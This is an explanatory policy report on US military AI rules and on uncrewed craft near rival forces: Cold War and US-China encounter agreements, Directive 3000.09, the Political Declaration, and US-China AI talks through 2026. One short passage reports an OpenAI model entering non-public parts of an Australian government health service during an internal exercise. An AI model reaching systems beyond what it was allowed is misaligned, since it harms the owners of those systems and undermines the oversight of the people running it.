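# US positions on rules for military AI and for uncrewed craft near rival forces

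## How rival militaries regulate encounters, and how that differs from regulating AI

The United States and its rivals operate uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft in the same international waters and airspace where their crewed forces already shadow one another. To identify what rules Washington has agreed or proposed for encounters between these craft and rival forces, one has to separate rules about encounters from rules about artificial intelligence. Since 2012 the US government has written a policy on its own autonomous weapons, asked other states to endorse principles for military AI, and talked with China about keeping people in charge of certain decisions. Its agreements with rivals on how ships and aircraft should behave at close quarters go back much further, to 1972.

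### Four kinds of commitment

Suppose a US uncrewed ship patrolling the South China Sea approaches a Chinese frigate. People might expect four kinds of government commitment to apply to the encounter.

- A responsible-use rule covers how a state designs, tests, approves and operates its own military AI. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is one. It would matter to the officials who reviewed an autonomous weapon before the ship carried it to sea.
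- A human-control pledge is a statement that people, not AI, will take a named class of military decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in November 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has no bearing on how the ship steers.
- An encounter rule is an agreed rule on how rival ships or aircraft behave when they meet. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972, for example, that their ships would not stage mock attacks on each other.
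- A crisis channel is an agreed way for two governments or militaries to contact each other about an incident. Under the same 1972 agreement, the two navies passed information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers each posted to the other's capital.

Only the encounter rule sets out what the two vessels should do as they approach each other. A government could test its ship thoroughly, keep a person in charge of every weapon and answer its rival's calls immediately, yet still have no understanding with that rival about how close the ship may come to the other vessel.

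Diplomats call many such arrangements confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals' conduct more predictable without limiting their weapons. The Federation of American Scientists counts the 1972 agreement as one because it doesn't restrict the size or weaponry of either force and aims to prevent accidents, miscalculation and failed communication. Some confidence-building measures don't regulate encounters at all. In the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), the Pentagon and China's Ministry of National Defense agreed to brief each other on major policy documents and to invite observers to exercises. Either side may leave by written notice, and the memorandum doesn't cover how ships should behave when they meet.

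Uncrewed craft also differ in who or what steers them. A remotely operated craft has a pilot or helmsman elsewhere, who watches through its sensors and sends commands over a radio or satellite link. An autonomous craft is steered by its own software, which may have to choose a course or speed without human input. Autonomy in steering is separate from autonomy in weapons. US policy defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An unarmed survey vessel that navigates by itself falls outside that definition, but it can still collide with a frigate. Whether the existing encounter rules cover uncrewed craft at all is disputed, but it is much clearer how they work between crewed ships and aircraft.

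### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

During the 1960s, US and Soviet warships bumped one another on purpose, aircraft buzzed ships, and crews aimed weapons in simulated attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes one of the worst cases, in May 1968, when a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS Essex and crashed into the Norwegian Sea on another, killing its entire crew. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970.

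In a US National Defense University study, *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) argue that the Soviet Union accepted when it did mainly because it feared escalation. A 1970 Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels had shown how many ships might be close enough to join in if a single collision led to shooting. During the talks, a Soviet interpreter admitted privately that naval leaders in Moscow doubted their younger commanders' ship-handling. By then, Soviet intelligence ships were working off the American coasts, where the US Navy could harass them just as easily. Relations between the two governments were also improving.

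John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. This executive agreement between the two governments continued with Russia after the Soviet Union ended. Ships operating near each other must remain well clear to avoid the risk of collision, and must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations. A ship conducting surveillance must keep a safe distance and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching. Ships in sight of each other use recognised signals. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) lists guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes among the things crews may not aim at the other side. Aircraft commanders must approach with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to each other's nonmilitary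 ships.

"Well clear" does not specify a distance. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed stand-off distance, but the American delegation refused. Pedrozo, a retired Navy captain and law professor, thinks the refusal was right and warns that China would use a similar concession to push US surveillance away from its coast. Without a fixed distance, each captain decides what is safe, so the rule depends on the two navies having roughly the same idea of good seamanship.

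The US and Soviet navies raised breaches first through their attachés and then at an annual meeting. They kept these meetings out of the news, which seems to have mattered a good deal. According to a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral conceding that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and would be punished. The meetings continued in years when the two governments had suspended all other military contacts, although Washington postponed one by six months in 1985 after a US Army major was killed in East Germany.

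Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the 1972 agreement, and that nearly 150 US and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. The agreement cannot explain all of the improvement, because Redden and Saunders record an earlier marked drop in late 1968 and 1969, when no agreement existed. Harassment picked up again in 1970, however, whereas the improvement after 1972 mostly lasted, which is stronger evidence that the agreement worked. There were exceptions, such as in 1988, when Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two US warships off Crimea.

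### The agreements with China

The United States and China built a similar arrangement in stages over seventeen years. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, or MMCA. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War associations. The MMCA is mainly a forum in which the two militaries are supposed to meet every year, take turns as host and keep the details confidential. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, its language includes many provisions of the 1972 agreement, but not the signalling system. Redden and Saunders consider it vaguer than the 1972 agreement and without the detailed rules of the road. They add that the Americans came to the meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese came to raise broader political and military issues.

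The MMCA also carries less authority than the 1972 agreement because it commits two defense ministries rather than two governments. China's leaders have more than once ordered their ministry to break off contacts, usually over a US action concerning Taiwan.

The missing signals came from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting of regional navy chiefs held every two years. In 1994 it considered a Pacific version of the 1972 agreement and gave it up, but kept the idea of a shared way for ships to talk. In April 2014, in Qingdao, China, 21 navies, including those of the US and China, endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It gives crews a list of English phrases and a system of coloured flares, Naval Technology reported at the time. It also advises commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or an aircraft's cockpit, and not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control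 radar (which directs weapons onto a target) at another country's vessel. CUES is not legally binding, and nobody reviews breaches. In a 2003 supplement to an earlier version, the symposium expressly declined to arbitrate disputes, which leaves complaints to the states concerned.

On 10 November 2014, seven months after Qingdao, the two defence ministries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (Department of Defense, 2014). Its preamble recalls CUES, the MMCA, the civil aviation convention and the binding international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. One annex defines terms and another covers meetings between surface ships. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's summary, military vessels are to keep a safe distance and avoid simulated attacks, in wording taken from the 1972 agreement. In September 2015, officials signed a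 supplement, also titled *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (Department of Defense, 2015), which added a third annex on encounters between military aircraft.

The air annex is the most detailed of the Chinese texts about conduct, but it also has the most loopholes. According to Glaser's *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (2015), pilots should identify themselves, state their intended manoeuvres, speak English and use the international distress frequencies. A prudent pilot avoids closing on the other aircraft at an uncontrolled rate or using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment. A commander who starts an intercept should keep a safe separation, and the intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Again, the text gives no figure for a safe separation. Pilots should follow the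 rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a phrase that The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) highlights, and they have no obligation to talk to each other. The two militaries take incidents to the MMCA.

Lawyers disagree about whether a text like this helps. Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, argue that it does harm. They write that international law already obliges military pilots to fly with due regard for the safety of others, and that a non-binding paper dilutes this duty by repeating it with "should" instead of "shall". Glaser calls the annex a milestone. Redden and Saunders found in 2012 that no universally agreed written procedure covered encounters between military aircraft in international airspace, which supports her view that there was a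 gap to fill. The duty of "due regard" is binding but general, and does not specify which frequency a pilot should use. The annex supplies such details but makes most of them optional. That is a modest gain, and it would be hard to show that the annex weakened the older duty in practice.

The United States has made or backed encounter rules elsewhere. It signed a memorandum with Russia to reduce the risk of incidents between coalition and Russian aircraft over Syria (Department of Defense, *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria*). In 2018 the United States and China both supported in principle the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guidelines on air encounters (Agence France-Presse, *US, China back military air rules to avoid mishaps*, 2018).

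### Why China held out, and how far signing changed its conduct

Beijing said it opposed an encounters agreement because the agreement would cast China as the new Soviet Union, an adversary that needed special handling. Many American officials shared this concern. In 2011 Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, said the ordinary collision regulations were enough and a separate set of rules would almost define the relationship as a bad one.

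China also had a more basic reason to be wary of rules for safer encounters: they would make American surveillance safer, and China wanted less of it. Most encounters happen inside China's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it has special rights over resources. The United States holds that foreign militaries may operate and gather intelligence there, while China regards such surveillance as hostile and illegal. Redden and Saunders interpret Chinese harassment as an instance of what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance": if every flight carries some risk of collision, the side that worries more about its crews may fly less often. Moscow was in a different position in 1972 because it had its own spy ships to protect across the ocean.

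According to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military Protocols* (2014), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, both governments had accepted by 2014 that they could not settle their legal dispute and that it was too risky to let an accident settle it. Xi and President Barack Obama had discussed rules of behaviour in June 2013. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew within 50 feet of a US Navy P-8 patrol aircraft (Glaser puts it at 30) and rolled to show its weapons. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, that near miss pushed Washington to get an agreement signed before the Beijing summit in November. Glaser credits Xi with much of the change on the Chinese side.

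Risky intercepts continued after China and the United States signed their agreements. On 15 September 2015, the day officials began signing the air annex, a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance aircraft. According to Clark, in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, the Pentagon later counted more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of US aircraft in the region between 2021 and 2023, more than in the whole decade before. The memorandum, its air annex and CUES were all in place during those years. The Pentagon itself judged which intercepts were risky, but labelling alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

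The MMCA working group, the forum for complaints, was idle for much of that time. It met in December 2021 and not again until April 2024, after Biden had obtained Xi's agreement to restart military talks. Before the 2024 talks, American officials said that unsafe behaviour toward US forces had already declined in the preceding months. If so, the decline began before the working group resumed reviewing cases, which suggests that orders from above explain it better than the review procedure does. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the Indo-Pacific, had also attributed the earlier rise in unsafe behaviour to orders, saying he believed Chinese crews had been told to be more aggressive and were obeying.

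A state can also switch to pressuring rivals with vessels that the rules don't cover. Williams (2021) points out in *What's Next for U.S.-China Military Relations?* that CUES and the 2014 memorandum do not expressly apply to coast guards or to China's maritime militia, which consists of fishing boats and purpose-built craft that work under military direction. He cites a count of 70 major incidents in the South China Sea from 2010 onward, 73 percent of which involved Chinese maritime law enforcement vessels. Chinese officials have been slow to bring those vessels under similar rules. Williams suggests this is because most encounters between the two countries near China's coast involve US Navy ships, so China would give up a useful tool and get little in return.

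## The rules Washington sets for itself and asks others to endorse

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. In 2023 the State Department began asking other governments to endorse principles for military AI that borrow heavily from it. Both texts cover responsible use, and neither has a rule on approaching a rival's ship or aircraft, but a few of their clauses affect what an uncrewed craft might do in an encounter.

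### Directive 3000.09

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets once activated, whereas a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to the glossary, a particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific group, but a general type of target does not. So a missile sent against one frigate chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself there, while a missile sent to search an area for any frigate of that class is autonomous.

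The directive bans neither kind. Both must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the policy's best-known phrase, but it is inexact, and the glossary doesn't define it. Commanders can exercise their judgment before a weapon fires, when they decide where to send it, for how long and against what. The phrase cannot mean that a person approves every shot, since that would rule out the autonomous weapons that the directive regulates. Other clauses make the phrase more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show the system's status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off.

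Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adaptive adversary, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. These requirements are meant to prevent what the directive calls an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. An accidental collision between two aircraft does not fit that definition well, because nobody has used force.

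Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, must all agree. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon is fielded, or made available for operational use, three officials must approve it again, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the research official. Their requirements at this stage include completed tests, trained operators, a full legal review and a system for monitoring the weapon in service. If developers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets, the weapon goes through both reviews again.

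In cases of urgent military need, any of these four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The separate section on testing has no such waiver. The directive also exempts four kinds of weapon from the review, though not from its other requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or craft with people on board, by engaging equipment rather than people, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number;
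- operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

"Operator-supervised" means that a person can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed craft matters most for encounters. It is worded more broadly than the exemption for crewed ships because it isn't limited to fast or massed attacks. If a rival's drone boat came close to a US uncrewed vessel protected by a supervised gun, the gun could select the boat as a target while an operator watched. The Pentagon could develop and field that gun without the senior review, though the law of war and the operator's rules of engagement would still apply. The directive gives no guidance on telling an attack from the close shadowing that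 rival navies routinely practise, and it doesn't specify whether a crewed boat counts as equipment.

Directive 3000.09 excludes "unarmed platforms", whether a person operates them remotely or they operate themselves. It therefore places no duty on the people who design or operate an unarmed surveillance drone or survey vessel, though such craft may still have to meet other Pentagon safety standards.

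### What changed in 2023

Most commentators thought the 2023 reissue changed the 2012 policy only modestly. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty, wrote that the new version did not radically change the earlier text and was an inadequate response to the risks. Lawfare also found little difference in substance, but welcomed a clearer account of which systems need more scrutiny. According to Breaking Defense, the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected AI to play a growing part in autonomous weapons.

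The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Two less noticed edits concern uncrewed craft. The 2012 exemptions covered only the defence of crewed bases and platforms, and the 2023 text added one for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 policy also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to choose their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text omits that rule. A weapon designed to choose targets after losing contact would now have an autonomous mode, so senior officials would generally review it and decide whether to allow it.

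### The update Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. Its stated purpose is to speed up adoption of AI. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and wants the updated directive to ensure that they "respect the chain of command".

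The memorandum emphasizes authority and doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". Commanders remain accountable, and no company may disable or materially alter a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. These provisions are compatible with the 2023 directive, but they would also be compatible with a looser one. Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and "associated guidance", which had included a framework forbidding agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

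A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the pace. He argued that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which host countries might withdraw the basing and overflight rights that US forces need. An adversary who understood this, he added, might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident. He asked Hegseth six questions, including whether allies receive briefings when autonomous weapons pass through their territory, and requested answers by 26 June. The point about manipulation also applies to encounters, since a rival that shadows an uncrewed craft every day has many chances to learn how it reacts.

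The Senate Armed Services Committee had already moved to write much of the existing policy into law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and its Republican majority accepted language that largely came from two senior Democrats. The draft would codify the review process and define "human judgment" more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

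Some reasons for revising the directive don't depend on wanting fewer safeguards. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for tightening the definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Yearly reviews also make sense for a technology that has changed so much since January 2023. The claim that bureaucracy holds back deployment is harder to assess, because the memorandum doesn't name any weapon that the senior review delayed.

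The Pentagon has also been slow to carry out its existing safeguards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that by April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI, and that in February the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan.

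The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new directive by early December. It may have issued one privately, but the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon has moved faster on the organisation that will field these systems. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target for its initial operations is 1 October 2027.

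### The Political Declaration

The State Department released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. That version listed twelve practices, while the one that other states endorsed in November has ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the November version with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene worked on the Declaration as a Pentagon adviser, so the commentary is close to an official reading.

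The drafters moved one of the two missing practices, a promise to keep talking, to a separate list of commitments. They dropped the other, which called on states to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. States that endorse the Declaration therefore make no promise about nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks don't explain the omission. The United States did not abandon the idea of human control, though, and Biden and Xi made a narrower statement about it a year later.

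The November text is also softer in two other places. It calls only for "appropriate care" in the development and use of military AI, where the February version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The February version also called on states to engineer systems that could detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people could disengage or deactivate if they misbehaved. The November text lists these abilities as examples of the "appropriate safeguards" that a state should adopt.

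That measure, paragraph J, is the part of the Declaration most relevant to uncrewed craft. Steene and Jenks explain that it covers every military use of AI, armed or not, and that lawful conduct can still have unintended consequences. The safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. Their example is a space rocket that monitors its own flight and destroys itself if something goes wrong, because software can react faster than a person on the ground. An aircraft close to a rival's patrol is a harder case because switching off its engine might itself cause an accident. A useful safeguard would have to move it to a safe course or return control to a pilot.

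Several other measures come from Pentagon policy. Senior officials should oversee AI with serious consequences, and Steene and Jenks cite the two-stage review in Directive 3000.09 as an example of this. States should also define what each system is for, test it throughout its life and train the people who use it.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023. They held a first plenary in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, including many American allies but not China or Russia.

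### Voluntary principles or a treaty

Steene and Jenks describe the Declaration as the beginning of a process that should lead to strong norms. They write that it is not legally binding and adds no obligations under international law, although all states have obligations under the law of armed conflict. Because the text is voluntary, it can cover far more than weapons, including software for payroll and promotions. It also preserves each state's freedom to develop military AI and defend itself, a stated goal of the US government.

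Supporters of a treaty answer that the existing law leaves too much to each military's discretion. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Critics have good reason to worry about the word "appropriate", which appears throughout both American texts, because it lets a state endorse the Declaration and then decide for itself what it has promised. The strongest reply is that a treaty would not restrain the main military powers if they refused to join it. But the Declaration has the same weakness, since the two rivals that the US Navy and Air Force meet most often have not endorsed it.

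Supporters of the two positions met in Geneva in 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats who said in September that American and Russian opposition was already putting an agreement in doubt. In November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two powers weakened the proposal over five days. A plan to "negotiate" a "protocol" became an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status the parties left open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

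Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and his headline blames both Russia and the United States. In his account of the last night, though, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions. The United States had helped to weaken the text before that, but he doesn't report that it would have blocked the final compromise on its own.

Before Trump returned to office, American officials opposed a treaty and preferred voluntary principles. His administration has pulled back from voluntary texts as well. In February 2026, at the third summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding closing document. The United States and China did not, although Washington had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits. The United States also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous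 weapons in November 2025, after supporting similar ones in 2023 and 2024.

The Declaration's current standing is less clear. NSPM-11 doesn't mention it, and the only task the memorandum gives diplomats is to produce a strategy for working with allies and partners against threats from foreign AI. The United States promised in the Declaration to promote the document's measures to the rest of the world, and its refusal to endorse a similar text in Spain is hard to reconcile with that promise.

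### An unarmed drone collides with a rival's aircraft

If a US surveillance drone hits a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea, whether either text applies depends on how the drone was flying and whether it was armed.

| The drone | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, with a remote pilot and no AI | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Unarmed, with AI steering it | Does not apply | Applies: defined uses, testing, training, safeguards |
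| Armed, with AI that can select targets | Applies: safety engineering, testing, human judgment and usually senior review | Applies, with senior oversight as well |

If AI was steering the unarmed drone, paragraph J fits the accident fairly well. The collision was an unintended consequence, and the United States should have built in a way to detect and avoid it. American investigators could ask whether engineers had tested the software near other aircraft and whether the operator knew how to take over. If a pilot on the ground was flying the drone without AI, investigators would have to look to ordinary aviation rules instead.

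The two texts would not have specified, in either case, how far the drone should stay from the fighter or how it should signal a turn, and they would not oblige Washington to contact Beijing afterwards. The Declaration requires systems that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but Steene and Jenks stress that this gives outsiders no right to audit them. The United States could refuse a Chinese request for the drone's flight data without breaking either set of rules.

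## What the United States and China have said to each other about military AI

China has not endorsed the Political Declaration, so anything it has promised Washington about military AI comes from direct talks. No joint text on the subject appears to exist. Each government published its own summary after each meeting, and the most recent promise is known only from an American official's television interview.

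### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names the leaders of the American team as Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials joined them. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office and the agencies in charge of science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

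According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry. Each side then issued its own statement.

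Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Geneva meeting focused on military applications but was mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. That is a little unfair to the Chinese delegation, which included the science and industry ministries, although the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it. If the meeting was about military AI, a bigger gap is that the American statement lists nobody from the Pentagon or China's defence ministry.

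Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this American wording. The Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point, so both governments are on record. The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't restrict the use of AI in conventional weapons, to detect an incoming attack, or to advise the person who decides.

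Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, called the results of the talks modest in its 2025 assessment, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The Geneva channel did not continue after the Biden administration. Before the two governments opened a new dialogue, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described the Lima statement as their only concrete understanding on AI.

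### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun discussed the agreement at a briefing on 19 May, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. The agreement included no commitment about weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, still thought it significant because the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official exchange on the subject.

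Different officials run the new talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side, and in September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The two economic teams discussed AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the officials might agree on some basic terms, such as what a frontier AI model is.

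The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published the results on the 26th. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan quotes the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which calls these a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026".

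CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites the White House as saying that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry spokesperson said only that Beijing took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to Yangcheng Pai's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ministry kept using "artificial intelligence". If "super intelligence" means only the most advanced models, the American term covers much less than the Chinese one. An ordinary autopilot or a program that recognises ships in video would count as artificial intelligence, but perhaps not as super intelligence.

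The Chinese readout also affirms that "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of Lima. However, the sentence is about AI in general and doesn't identify any decision that a person must make.

### What counts as an SI incident

Neither government has published a definition. Bessent has described the channel as a way for one country to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its SI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be, or what the government that receives an alert should do.

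In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individuals. Whether Washington should have alerted Beijing is debatable. An advanced American model went where it should not have gone, but the incident happened on a third country's system and had no obvious effect on China.

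A collision between a navy drone and a frigate would be just as hard to classify. The drone's software might not qualify as an SI model, and the two navies would probably learn of the collision before their finance officials did. Bessent's description of the agenda suggests that it concerns commercial AI laboratories more than navies. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Chinese summary from September did not list those topics.

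It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to advance the dialogue. Two days before that meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for a separate session, and there appears to be no public report that one took place by the end of the month. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the promised exchange.

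### The military crisis channel

China's list from the September visit also records that the two militaries agreed to finish, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments said they would speed up work in this area, but that the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement had little detail.

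This planned memorandum is separate from the channel for AI incidents and from the 2014 memorandum on encounters. It would set up a crisis channel between the armed forces, which officers could presumably use after a clash whether or not AI was involved. That makes it more relevant to a collision at sea than the channel for AI incidents.

US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese side. According to the American account, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed that practical communication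 measures were important and discussed additional channels. Chen Xi, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, put more weight on carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and on avoiding miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026).

Neither account mentions AI or the memorandum. The Pentagon added that it would continue discussions with the Chinese military in the coming months, which suggests that the text was not ready. China's summary of the MMCA talks in Shanghai later in November, in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), doesn't mention the memorandum either. The two militaries may have signed it without announcing it, but these accounts don't indicate that they did.

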